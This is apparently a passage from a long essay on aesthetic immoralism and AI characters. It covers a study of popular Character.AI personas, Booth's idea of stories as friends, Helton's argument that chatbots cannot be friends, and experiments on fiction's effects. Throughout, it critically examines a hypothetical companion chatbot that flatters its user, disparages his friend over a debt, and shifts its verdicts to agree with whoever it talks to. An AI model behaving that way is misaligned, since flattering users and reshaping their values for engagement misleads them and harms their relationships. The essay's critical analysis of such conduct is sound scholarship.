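Recent defenders of immoralism have focused on how close the link between flaw and merit has to be. Herbert (2024), in *In Defense of Immoralism*, argues that an indirect link is enough if it is necessary. On this view, it doesn't matter that viewers value the tension in *The Sopranos* and not the immorality itself, as long as the tension couldn't exist without the flaw. Herbert concludes that Eaton's and Kieran's defenses of immoralism both succeed.

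Stear (2022), in *Immoralism is Obviously True*, argues that philosophers have been asking an ambiguous question. On one reading, which he called counterfactual in an earlier talk, *Is Aesthetic Immoralism Obviously True?* (2019), the question is whether a work would have been aesthetically different if it had been morally different. Immoralism is then the obvious answer, since cleaning up a wicked satire can easily make it dull. On the other reading, the question is whether a moral flaw improves a work by virtue of being a moral flaw. Stear argues that theories about this either rely on assumptions that their opponents reject or turn into counterfactual theories. His paper supports immoralism less than its title suggests, because he thinks the counterfactual question is philosophically uninteresting.

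That question, however, is the useful one for someone designing an AI character. A designer can ask whether a pirate would be worse company if he stopped robbing people, without deciding whether his wickedness improves him because it is wicked.

Hulbert (2026), in *A production-oriented counterexample to Ethicism*, looks for the flaw in how an artist makes a work. The example is a Bristol mural by the graffiti artist Banksy of a giant teddy bear about to throw a petrol bomb at riot police. Hulbert argues that painting illegally in a public place is a moral defect but also gives graffiti much of its power. Ethicists can reply that their view concerns the attitudes a work expresses, not how it was made, but Hulbert thinks the act of protest is part of what graffiti means. The argument is hard to apply to AI characters, since training a companion on stolen letters, for example, would not make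 it more interesting to talk to.

### The dangerous lovers of Character.AI

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied the characters that people make and choose on Character.AI, where users write and share character descriptions. Between April and August 2025, the researchers collected descriptions of 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators. They analysed 2,468 of these in English: the 1,468 most popular, measured by likes and messages exchanged, and a random sample of 1,000. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit communities where users discuss the service.

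| What the description established | Most popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or the suggestion of one | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Membership of the mafia or another crime group | 8% | 3% |

Every dangerous trait was more common among the popular characters, and obsession and violence were about twice as common. In intimate relationships with unequal power, the character usually had more power than the user, for example as the user's boss. A character called "Mafia Boss Fling" had more than 133 million interactions, compared with a median of 796 in the random sample. Among popular characters whose descriptions mentioned gender, 87% included at least one man.

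These figures show what creators wrote and which characters were used most, but not what happened in the conversations, or even whether a violent description reliably produces a violent character. A character may also be popular for other reasons, such as an existing fan community. And as Kieserman and colleagues note, kidnappers and abusive lovers are common in romance novels and fan fiction, so chatbots may only be meeting a demand that already existed.

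The Reddit posts give some evidence of what users wanted. One person acted out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. Some complained that characters made unwanted sexual advances, but complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Another user wanted a character to fall in love, "but not right away", and the character proposed after a single compliment. Some users worried about how long they spent on the service, and several posted screenshots showing more than 19 hours in a day. People who post on Reddit may differ from other users, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are.

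Some of the descriptions look like sketches of rough heroes. One popular character could be harsh but was "much nicer to you", and would kill for the user. The user can enjoy a dangerous man's charm while he harms someone else. Viewers of *The Sopranos* can enjoy Tony's charm too, but the show's writers decide when they see his victims. In a chat, the victims may never appear unless someone writes them in.

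### Stories that do not end

*Man Bites Dog* depends on the order of its scenes. Its makers knew that anyone who kept watching would laugh first and see the rape afterwards. A chatbot's user may never see such a scene, because the chat takes place in what Kieserman and colleagues call an environment with "no inherent end". The user could enjoy a killer's jokes for six months without reaching the scene in which they stop being funny, or could steer the story somewhere more pleasant if that scene did arrive. Only the first step of Kieran's argument would then be true of the chat, since the user would have laughed at the violence without learning anything from it.

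Eaton's argument depends less on an ending. *The Sopranos* sustained its tension over several years, and a chatbot could in principle do the same. But someone has to control that tension, and a system that readily affirms its user is badly suited to control it. If the user writes that the mafia boss's victims deserved what they got, an agreeable system will invent victims who did, and the user will then have no resistance for the story to overcome.

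Interactivity could also strengthen Kieran's argument. The outline of his essay suggests that people relax their moral standards for fiction partly because they can't intervene in it, but a user can. If the user suggests forging the clerk's signature, the swindler does it, and the clerk later loses his home, the user has taken part in the wrongdoing, at least within the story. Like a member of the camera crew in *Man Bites Dog*, the user may learn more from the scene than a viewer who only laughed.

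Somebody would have to build that scene in. The company could limit the swindle to a fixed number of episodes and instruct the system to return to the clerk's losses near the end, even if the user would rather hear about the money. The system might then ask the user what it was like to help, though a good final scene would probably make the question unnecessary.

### What would earn the immoralist's defence

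An immoralist could defend a morally flawed AI character if it met several conditions. The flaw has to contribute something the character would otherwise lack. A mafia boss needs to be menacing, but he probably doesn't need to be racist. The system also has to keep the harm he does in view, so that the user can't remove it from the story without noticing. Kieran's version of the defence requires something that turns the experience into insight, such as a reversal or an ending. Eaton's requires the conflict between attraction and disgust to last. In both versions, the bad attitude has to stay within a fiction that the user has chosen.

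Most role-play doesn't need to meet these conditions. If a user enjoys a pirate character without being invited to approve of real robbery, there may be no moral flaw to defend. The conditions matter when a role-play encourages a bad attitude that people could apply to their own lives. One Character.AI description introduced a man as "abusive and doesn't love you", then told users that they had found a way to make him fall in love. Users might learn something worth knowing if the story showed them how reasonable staying with him had come to seem. But if he just became loving as soon as they wanted him to, the story would teach them that an abuser will change if his partner is patient.

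Harold argues that critics should judge a work by its intended audience, and that *American Psycho* was not written for children. At the time of the study, Character.AI accepted users aged 13 and over, and 20% of the popular characters had a school or educational setting. An argument that relies on adults' ability to imagine an attitude without adopting it does little to justify offering an abusive boyfriend character to a 13-year-old. The company has since announced a ban on users under 18.

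The companion that calls the friend petty doesn't meet these conditions, because its contempt is not part of a fiction. The man might eventually reread its messages and be ashamed of how much he enjoyed them, but the companion would only have given him something to reflect on.

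## How a character's company could change a person's values

The companion has been telling the man for months that his friend is petty. If he came to share its contempt for people who want their money back, he might not be able to say when that happened. A character can teach values in at least five ways, only one of which involves telling anyone what to believe.

### Ways to teach a value

The most obvious way a character could change a person's values is by stating a principle. Suppose the companion says that real friends don't keep track of what they owe each other. The man can repeat this, try it on other cases, and notice that he would object if someone who owed him money said it. A critic can also easily find the principle in the transcript.

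A character can also change what its user notices. The companion may ask about the tone of the friend's last message but never ask whether the friend can pay his own rent. After a few months of such questions, the man may read every message for its tone, even though he has not accepted any principle about debts.

Emotions can become habits too. Each time the man describes the quarrel and receives sympathy, he feels wronged again, and practice may make the feeling come more easily. Fiction also gives people emotional practice. In *Against Ethical Criticism*, Posner (1997) is sceptical about literature's moral benefits, but he agrees that readers of *King Lear* feel something like what the failing king and his wicked daughters feel.

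Users may copy a character without being asked to. If an AI companion answers rude messages with sarcasm, a user learns one way to answer them. The user may even ask the companion to draft a reply to a friend, which a character in a novel can't do, and send it under their own name.

Finally, a character's choice of words can suggest what everyone else considers normal. In Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*, Fanny Price grows up among rich relatives whose vocabulary puts good manners in place of good morals. In Posner's summary of a reading by the legal scholar James Boyd White, Fanny is slow to see through them partly because she has no other words to think in. A user whose companion calls every request for money petty could have the same difficulty. He may also assume that the companion's replies reflect general opinion because it was trained on so much human writing, but they would be poor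 evidence of that, since its developer has trained it to prefer some replies to others.

A character can state a good principle while setting a bad example, as a companion does when it praises forgiveness but makes fun of the friend. The effects may also be hard to detect. If a researcher asked the man whether people should repay loans, he would probably say yes, as he always has. Asking him to describe the quarrel, and seeing whether he mentions the loan, might reveal more.

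### Stories as would-be friends

The literary critic Wayne Booth explained the influence of stories by comparing them to friends. *The Company We Keep* (1988) opens with Paul Moses, a black colleague who refused to teach *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* because he thought it harmed him and his students. Booth and his other colleagues were shocked, and Booth decided that Moses could not read properly. According to a guide to Booth's work from the University of Waterloo, he came to see the complaint as legitimate criticism, and wrote the book to find out what had been wrong with his reaction.

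The friend in Booth's comparison is the implied author, the mind and values that a reader infers from a whole text. The implied author is different from the narrator. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, the butler who tells the story misses much of what it means, but readers infer an author who understands it. The implied author may also be better company than the actual writer, since Booth pictured it as the writer without the dull and weak moments. Antczak (1995), in *Rhetoric and Pluralism*, traces the idea to Booth's first book, *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), which treated texts as interactions between people instead of freestanding structures.

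Devereaux calls Booth's notion of the implied author "murky", because Booth sometimes means a self that the writer creates and sometimes the intelligence that seems to organise the work. The second meaning suits chatbots better, since no person wrote the companion's replies. The companion's implied author is the kind of intelligence that would say those things to its users month after month.

According to Booth, a story influences its readers by getting them to want things. A revenge thriller makes readers hope that the villain will suffer, fear that he will escape, and feel satisfied when he dies. Readers really feel this hope while it lasts, even though the villain is invented. Booth calls the whole sequence of hope, fear and satisfaction a pattern of desire, and he thinks it matters more than any single message a reader could take from the story.

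In *Reading for Life*, a review of Booth's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1989) gives the example of David Copperfield, who endures a cruel stepfather by keeping company with Tom Jones and Robinson Crusoe in the novels he reads. She thinks these friendships helped give him a generous, susceptible heart. Readers of Dickens's novel may also notice a change in themselves when they find they love some of its worse characters too much to judge them strictly.

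Booth advises readers to question an implied author as they would question anyone who wanted to be their friend. They should ask whether this author wishes them well or is the only one who stands to gain, what sort of person they have to be while they read, and whether friends could live well by the desires that the story encourages. The would-be friend may turn out to be a prophet, a bully or "a quack therapist". Booth takes his highest standard from Aristotle, who thought that friends can offer each other pleasure or usefulness, but that in the fullest friendships they share aspirations that make life together worth having.

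Booth thought that some friends do us good although they are immoral by many standards, and that refusing all risky company is a worse fault than keeping some of it. So readers should let a strange story affect them, then compare the desires it gave them with those they would like to have. Someone might be glad to have read the thriller and still not want to enjoy seeing others suffer.

### Coduction

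Booth expected readers to do all this with the help of others. He coined the word "coduction", from the Latin for "together" and "to lead", for the way people reach a judgement of a story by comparing experiences. Someone making a coduction says, in effect, "Of the works of this kind that I know, and after hearing from other reasonably qualified readers, I think this is one of the weaker ones, and here are my reasons." They then ask what others think of that judgement.

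Booth contrasts coduction with deduction, in which a critic reasons that a poem contains a false doctrine and must therefore be bad. A coduction begins with the experience of reading and stays open to revision. Booth's own opinion of Rabelais changed in this way. Posner recounts that Booth enjoyed the books less after he became aware, through feminism, of their misogyny.

It is hard to decide who counts as a qualified reader. The Waterloo guide criticizes Booth for mostly ignoring critics he considers extreme and never explaining who should decide which critics those are. Paul Moses's case makes this criticism more serious. His colleagues had compared their experiences and agreed with one another, but they had dismissed Moses, the one reader who could have corrected them. A coduction among people who share a blind spot may make them more confident without correcting it.

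### Whether well-read people are better people

Booth also believed that stories change how people behave, and wrote that everyone who has read with intense engagement "knows" it. Their conviction is weak evidence, because people can easily be wrong about what has changed them. Posner attacked Booth and Nussbaum on this point in a 1997 essay, and both replied in 1998.

Posner's main argument is that well-read people are no better than anyone else. People often described Germany as the world's most cultured nation, yet cultured Germans served Hitler, many of them enthusiastically. Oliver Wendell Holmes, probably the best-read judge in the history of the US Supreme Court, wrote the opinion that upheld compulsory sterilisation, reasoning that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Professors of literature do not seem to lead better lives than people who never read the classics. Understanding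 others doesn't make anyone good either, since great demagogues understand people very well. Posner accepts the comparison of books to friends, but he points out that bad people have friends too, and that many books would be dangerous friends. He thinks dangerous books are unlikely to lead readers astray and good ones are unlikely to improve them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum replied that she had never made a claim about literature in general, only about a small group of carefully chosen novels. She thought these could have a good influence, other things being equal, on people who become immersed in them rather than read them as a painful duty. She agreed that empathy is not enough to make people act well, but thought it was likely to lead to compassion in those whose early upbringing had taught them concern for others.

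Posner's examples can't settle the question. Holmes might have been even harsher if he had read nothing, and people who become professors of literature may differ from other people before they start. Experiments on readers try to make a better comparison, between similar people who have and haven't read the same story. But Nussbaum's conditions could make her claim impossible to refute. If every reader who fails to improve is then judged to have read without immersion, no result can count against her. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure immersion before they looked for any improvement.

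Posner also complains that Nussbaum chose novels she already agreed with, such as Dickens's *Hard Times*, and that she should have compared works with opposing moral outlooks. This is a good objection to the idea that she got her values from the novels, but it doesn't show that the novels can't pass those values on to other people. An AI developer similarly decides what its character should value before any user meets it.

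His scepticism also has limits. He says that few people doubt the effect of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* on the campaign against slavery, and he accepts that particular books can change people through the information they convey or the emotions they arouse. He doubts that novels can teach lawyers and judges about social problems, partly because readers can dismiss what they read as fiction. The man can't dismiss his companion's remarks so easily, because they are about his actual friend.

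Posner prefers to say that literature helps people become what they already are. A reader of John Donne's love poems may realise that he already thinks love is the most important thing in the world, but the poems won't persuade anyone of it. Nussbaum answered that this is a moral role, and the companion example shows why she is right. The man may at first be only irritated by his friend's messages. If the companion helps him "realise" that he has always found the friend petty, he will probably treat the friend differently, even though the companion may hardly have persuaded him of anything.

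### Truths that a novel cannot confirm

The philosopher Jerome Stolnitz raised another objection in "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992). Suppose *Pride and Prejudice* teaches that pride and prejudice can keep attractive people apart. Stolnitz thought that such truths were banal and that works of art never confirm them. Elizabeth and Darcy are invented, so anyone who wants evidence about pride has to look at actual couples. If another novel implied the opposite, art would give readers no way to decide which was right.

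*King Lear*, for example, seems to teach that old people shouldn't put themselves in their children's power. Posner argues that old people who keep control of their property attract con men and gold-diggers, so they may do better to depend on their families and hope that none of their children is like Lear's daughter Goneril. The play can't establish which advice is better.

Nussbaum answers that moral knowledge is a kind of perception rather than a list of truths. Following Henry James, she describes it as "seeing a complex, concrete reality in a highly lucid and richly responsive way". Her main example is James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, in which Maggie Verver discovers that her husband has been having an affair with her best friend, Charlotte. Late in the novel, Maggie watches her husband waiting restlessly and Charlotte in distress, and then closes her eyes. In *Literature and Ethical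 Theory*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that readers who follow this scene exercise their own moral abilities as well as observing someone else's moral thinking, because they have to work out what Maggie sees and what she mercifully declines to see.

Noël Carroll defends a similar view with a simpler example. A description of Mumbai's roads can convey what the congestion is like, which a reader wouldn't learn just from being told that the roads are overcrowded. Someone choosing between courses of action needs this kind of knowledge about what each would be like. Carroll uses the term "cultivation approach" for the idea that art educates by exercising people's perception, imagination and emotions as well as their understanding of moral concepts they already have.

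These replies answer the charge of banality better than the charge about confirmation, because a vivid perception can still be wrong. Posner notes that readers may find Maggie an insufferable rich girl and side with the adulterers, and Nussbaum herself later criticised Maggie and her father for treating their spouses like fine antique furniture. A novel that vividly portrayed every creditor as grasping would also train its readers' perception, but it would make them worse judges of creditors.

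An AI character has one advantage over a novel, which is that the user can check its claims about real people. The man could ask his friend whether he is short of money. But the man is also in a worse position than a novel's reader. Nussbaum thinks that novels let people practise perceiving others accurately and mercifully before they attempt it in their own lives, where bias makes it harder. The man has a month's rent at stake, and the companion is training his perception on the case in which he is most biased.

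### A friend who adjusts to the reader

Booth's comparison needs adjusting to fit an AI character. The implied author of Austen's *Emma* makes the same offer to every reader and can't reply to any of them. Readers who dislike its opinions can close the book, but they can't change them. Booth valued such encounters. He said that if he had only wanted his beliefs reinforced, he could have stayed at home instead of reading Rabelais, and that the greatest gift of powerful fiction is learning to meet other people where they live. An AI character that shifts towards its user's opinions gives the user very little practice at this.

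The pattern of desire is also different. A thriller has to make readers want the villain to suffer, whereas the man already wants to be in the right, and the companion can satisfy him within seconds. He may learn to want more of its agreement. Booth would ask who gains from this. The company earns money from a customer who keeps coming back, whether or not he makes up with his friend. This is a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't prove anything is wrong, since a physiotherapist also earns more from patients who return. According to Nussbaum's review, Booth also thought a good friendship is voluntary. Few users choose the companion's attitude to debt, even though they choose to open the app.

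Adapting to a user is not always a fault. A book has the same words for a reader who is too hard on himself and one who is too easy on himself, but a good friend would speak to the two differently. Whether adapting is a fault depends mainly on whether the character changes its explanation or its verdict. A doctor may explain a diagnosis differently to a nurse and to a frightened child, but shouldn't change the diagnosis to please either of them.

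A critic could test the companion by describing the rent quarrel to it twice, once as the man would and once as his friend would. A fair character might be gentler with whichever man it was talking to, but it would take the loan seriously both times. If it told each man that the other was being petty, a critic could infer that its implied author had a policy of agreeing with the customer and no view about debts.

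Coduction also becomes harder, because two users of a companion have no shared text to compare, and each may have met a character that had adjusted to him. They would learn more if they both described the same quarrel to the companion in the same words and compared its replies. If the man wants to know whether the companion is a good influence, he would do better to ask another person than to ask the companion, because a character that adapts to him can't supply the independent experience that a coduction needs. A different company's character might also help, although two systems trained in similar ways could share a bias.

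### Whether the friend has to be real

Some philosophers would object to calling an AI character a friend at all. Grace Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Two individuals are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's own sake, and is therefore disposed to look after the other for the other's own sake.
2. Something can receive care for its own sake only if it has interests of its own, which don't just derive from its function or from what other people want.
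3. Present language models have no such interests, so looking after one is like servicing a car or storing a record collection carefully.
4. Present language models also lack consciousness, emotions and deep values, so they cannot care about a user, even if their words comfort him.
5. So people and present chatbots cannot be friends.

The third and fourth steps are assumptions about today's systems, which Helton thinks few theorists seriously dispute. To the objection that a devoted user may have a caring disposition whatever the system is like, she replies that friendship is valuable partly because it is mutual, which requires a friend who can receive the care. Even if she were wrong about the user's side, the fourth step would be enough for her conclusion, because friendship needs care from both parties.

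In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, also from 2026, Helton argues that some of these relationships are bad in themselves, whatever their effects. She considers the capacity for friendship one of the central human capacities, like the capacity for knowledge. She thinks someone who tries to exercise it with a chatbot is bound to fail, like someone who seeks knowledge through pseudoscience, and that being thwarted in this way is bad for people. Her argument applies only to people who are attempting friendship, not to those practising Russian or social skills. She also accepts that relief from loneliness may outweigh the harm.

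Helton's argument includes users who know that the chatbot doesn't care about them but constantly feel as if it did. One reader of her essay objected in a comment that blocking somebody's path is wrong because it frustrates what he is trying to do, whereas a man who ties his own legs together, perhaps for a comedy act, has suffered no wrong. Similarly, a user who knowingly talks to a chatbot as if to a friend, because it makes him feel less lonely, may get what he wanted. The objection seems right about him, but Helton's argument is more convincing about users who want a friend and believe they have found one.

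Booth's test doesn't require friendship in Helton's sense. The implied author of *Emma* has no interests and can't care about anybody, but readers can still ask what kind of company it offers. If Helton's argument ruled out the test for chatbots, it would also rule it out for novels. Even for the question that seems most to require a real friend, whether the would-be friend wishes the reader well, a critic can substitute whether someone who wished the man well would have said what the companion said. Such a person would probably have mentioned the loan by now, so the companion fails the test, whatever its inner life is like.

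Even so, readers of *Emma* don't expect its author to worry about them when they are ill. A companion that tells its user it missed him encourages him to expect such concern, and Helton's argument helps explain what is wrong with encouraging him. This fault is separate from any bad values the companion teaches, since a homework assistant that nobody mistakes for a friend could still teach a whole class to sneer at people who ask for refunds.

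## What experiments show about fiction's effects on its audience

Posner and Nussbaum had few experiments to draw on when they argued about whether novels improve people. Since then, psychologists have randomly assigned thousands of people to read a story, something else or nothing. Most of these experiments test whether fiction helps people understand others, which is easier to measure than whether it gives them better values. Other researchers have tested whether stories change opinions, and a few have followed the audiences of serial dramas for months. Serial dramas most resemble an AI companion that someone talks to every evening, but they are the least studied.

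### A short story and a test of reading faces

In 2013, the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading literary fiction improves theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They argued that readers have to infer a great deal about literary characters, whereas characters in popular fiction are more predictable. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, an annotated edition of their paper, describes their five experiments.

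In the first experiment, 86 people each read one of six short texts, three literary fiction and three nonfiction. They then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which they looked at photographs of the area around people's eyes and chose which of several words described what each person was feeling. The other experiments, with 114, 69, 72 and 356 people, compared literary fiction with popular fiction, and two of them also included a group that read nothing. The literary texts were mostly by prizewinners, and the popular ones came from bestsellers or an anthology. Readers of literary fiction scored higher on the eyes test in all four experiments that used it, and in the remaining experiment they made fewer mistakes on a similar test of faces.

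The detailed results were less impressive. A test of whether people could follow somebody else's false belief showed no effect in either experiment that used it. On another test, the largest experiment found a benefit only on the easier questions, where readers of literary fiction were 98% accurate and readers of popular fiction 96%. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. After Kidd and Castano adjusted for factors such as education and gender, the four probabilities for the eyes test were 5%, 4%, 5% and 6%. If the effect were real and the samples large enough, some of these figures should have been much lower. Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues checked this pattern formally in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* and judged the original findings to be weak evidence, although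 their own repetition of one experiment gave largely similar results.

Most other attempts to repeat the finding have failed. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) had three research groups assign 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing, and found no advantage for literary fiction on the eyes test. Kidd and Castano objected that some participants had not really read the texts and that the random assignment had gone wrong. Panero's group replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves...* that the original pattern did not appear even when Kidd and Castano reanalysed the data in their preferred way. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from leading journals, and Kidd and Castano's was among those whose results they could not reproduce.

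FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, a public record of replications, lists four failures, one success and one mixed result. The mixed result comes from Kidd and Castano themselves, who ran three more experiments and counted one as a success and two as uninformative failures. Reading a few pages of literary fiction may still improve theory of mind slightly, but any effect is probably too small for experiments with 70 or 80 people to detect reliably.

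### What the experiments show together

*Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It covered 53 results from 14 studies, with 1,615 people who read fiction and 1,843 who read nonfiction or nothing. Fiction readers did better on social tasks by 0.15 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.02 to 0.29.

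An effect of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen fiction reader would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 54% of the time. On the eyes test, the difference would be less than one extra correct answer. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculated that an experiment would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. They considered the result robust, but leaving out any one of four studies made it fall just short of statistical significance.

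*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) used far more data. It combined 371 results from 70 experiments, with more than 11,000 participants, and found almost the same average benefit, 0.14. It also analysed 114 studies of how much fiction people had read over their lives. A correlation can run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly.

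| Outcome | Effect of being assigned fiction, in standard deviations | Correlation with lifetime fiction reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Empathy** | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| **Understanding others' mental states** | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| **Moral thinking** | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| **Judgements of other social groups** | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) |
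| **Verbal abilities** | Not analysed | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.50) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for moral thinking include zero in both columns, so neither set of studies establishes that fiction readers think better about moral questions. The studies don't rule out such an effect either, since the experiments are also compatible with an effect as large as the one on empathy.

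The average benefit of fiction was 0.23 when the comparison group read nothing but only 0.10 when it read nonfiction, so some of the apparent effect must come from reading in general. Published experiments found an average benefit of 0.18, and unpublished ones only 0.04. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is a reason to suspect that disappointing results are harder to find and that the true average is below 0.14.

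Most of the texts were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, and defenders of the novel could reasonably object that hardly anyone expects a few pages to change a reader. Wimmer and colleagues found no sign that longer texts had greater benefits, although the range of lengths was too narrow to test this properly. They suggest that a short story may only warm readers up for the test that follows, as a few minutes of mental arithmetic might.

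Longer experiments have not supported the idea so far. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) had 104 people read a whole book over seven days, and tested them before, afterwards and again a week later. The kind of book they read made no detectable difference to how their social and moral thinking developed. *The impact of fiction reading* (2023) describes an experiment in which people read fiction, read nonfiction or gave up reading for pleasure. The fiction group did no better than the others on any social outcome, while the nonfiction readers showed more empathy than those who had given up reading. Both samples were small by Dodell-Feder and Tamir's standard, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit, but neither supports the view that reading a whole novel has benefits that reading a short extract lacks.

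### Why keen readers may score higher anyway

People who read a lot of fiction do tend to be slightly better at understanding others, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Fiction may improve this ability, but people who are already curious about others may also enjoy novels more. Vocabulary could also explain the correlation, because a child who knows more words will find it easier both to read novels and to choose between "wistful" and "apprehensive" on the eyes test. This explanation is plausible because lifetime reading correlated much more strongly with verbal abilities than with empathy.

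The correlation between reading and empathy is weak. At 0.11, it means that differences in reading account for about 1% of the differences in empathy. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (Wimmer, Currie and Friend, 2021) found no evidence among 150 university students that those who had read more fiction had better social or moral abilities.

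A survey of AI users would have the same problem, since stubborn people may choose companions that flatter them. Asking how long each person had used the companion wouldn't solve it, because those who disliked being flattered would probably have stopped using it.

### Understanding people and treating them well

Even a large improvement on the eyes test would not be a moral improvement, because the test measures whether people can recognise a feeling, not what they would do next. Someone who sees more clearly that a friend is embarrassed to ask for his money back may repay him at once or realise that he can safely put it off. The swindler in the role-play needs to notice when the clerk is anxious, and would probably score well on the test. Posner made much the same point about demagogues.

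Psychologists disagree about what the test measures. Dodell-Feder and Tamir count it as a test of working out mental states, while Wimmer and colleagues (2024) count it as a test of recognising emotions and therefore of empathy. Both abilities are very different from a person's values. Only one of the 53 results in the earlier meta-analysis came from a measure of helpful behaviour. Wimmer and colleagues had more moral measures, including questions about how important being a moral person is to participants and how acceptable they find various harmful acts. These measures are more relevant to a critic of an AI character, and they are the ones on which fiction's effect remains in doubt.

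The experiments also rarely test for harm. Fewer than a fifth of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis of experiments concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice. Several studies have found that a suitable story can reduce prejudice. But the philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend, cited by Wimmer and colleagues, point out that such studies leave open whether other stories increase it. Researchers who hope that fiction is good for people will naturally choose stories that seem likely to do them good. An average over those stories is weak evidence about the thousands of novels that nobody would choose for such an experiment.

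### Stories that change opinions

Research on persuasion is more useful here because it tests whether people move towards a story's outlook, whatever that outlook is. Its central idea is transportation, which means being so absorbed in a story that one stops noticing one's surroundings. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a student whose little sister is killed in a shopping mall by a psychiatric patient. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with opinions the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. When asked to circle anything that seemed false, the more absorbed readers circled less. Telling readers that the story was fiction made little difference.

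The usual explanation is that people argue back when they notice someone trying to persuade them, and an absorbed reader is too busy following the story to argue. But a reader who already feared psychiatric patients might also have found this story more gripping, so the link between absorption and opinion doesn't by itself show which caused the other. The opinion was also a harsh generalisation from one invented murder, so an absorbing story may teach a bad lesson very effectively.

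*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared a story with a factual message such as a brochure. Immediately afterwards, the stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations. Transportation, or absorption in the story, accounted for only about 0.01 of that difference, though few of the studies had measured it. So stories may well persuade people, but absorption explains less of the effect than the theory's popularity suggests.

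Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, give a much larger estimate of how films, television and radio dramas affect audiences. They collected 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people, published between 2009 and 2020. Compared with people who saw nothing or something unrelated, audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.24 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.28 on attitudes, 0.32 on beliefs and 0.21 on behaviour. Programmes that campaigners designed to teach something were no more persuasive than ordinary entertainment, which suggests that a story doesn't need a deliberate lesson to influence people.

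These figures are probably too high for ordinary life. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories, where participants had little choice but to watch, and 0.11 in field experiments, where the confidence interval included zero. When it wasn't clear which way a story should move people, Rahmani and colleagues counted any movement as positive, which can only raise the average. Stories did not clearly persuade people more than factual messages with the same content. Their main advantage may be that people will spend an evening watching a drama but not reading a leaflet. A companion that users enjoy talking to has the same advantage.

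### Whether the influence fades or grows

A story's influence on readers' beliefs may grow rather than fade with time. For *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated story. The false claims influenced readers' beliefs immediately, and the influence was larger among readers tested two weeks later. One explanation is that readers at first discount a claim because they remember that it came from a made-up story, but later they forget where they heard it and still remember the claim.

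If this happened often, the companion's remarks could become more influential after the man stopped using it. He might remember the claim that people who chase small debts are petty but forget that he had heard it only from an app. But the evidence that influence generally grows is weak. Oschatz and Marker found that stories' advantage over factual messages was about the same an average of two months later (0.16) as it was immediately (0.14). Both kinds of message could still have lost influence at the same rate. In Rahmani and colleagues' collection, effects measured after more than a day averaged 0.20, compared with 0.27 for those measured immediately. Those averages come from different studies, so they are a poor guide to how the effect changes in any one person. Almost all the studies that tested people both early and late found that the effect declined, though in some it was still detectable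 after more than a year.

A single story's influence therefore probably shrinks within days without disappearing. This fading may matter less for an AI companion than for a film, since the companion can repeat its opinion every evening.

### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck, describes one of the best experiments on long exposure to fiction, which took place in Rwanda ten years after the 1994 genocide. Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas for a year. One was about two fictional villages in conflict, with characters who fall in love across the divide and speak out against leaders who call for violence. The other was about health. Both groups therefore had the company and entertainment of a regular serial, and only its subject differed.

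The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence. But it changed their perceptions of social norms, meaning what people in their community do and ought to do, on matters such as marriage between groups, trust and open disagreement. It also changed their behaviour. At the end of the study, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand them to a local official without much discussion, while groups that had heard the reconciliation drama were more likely to disagree openly and to arrange to share them.

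A researcher who had asked only about personal beliefs would have concluded that a year of drama had little effect. The companion's influence might be just as easy to miss. The man could still believe that people should repay their debts but come to think that most people would ignore a friend who kept asking.

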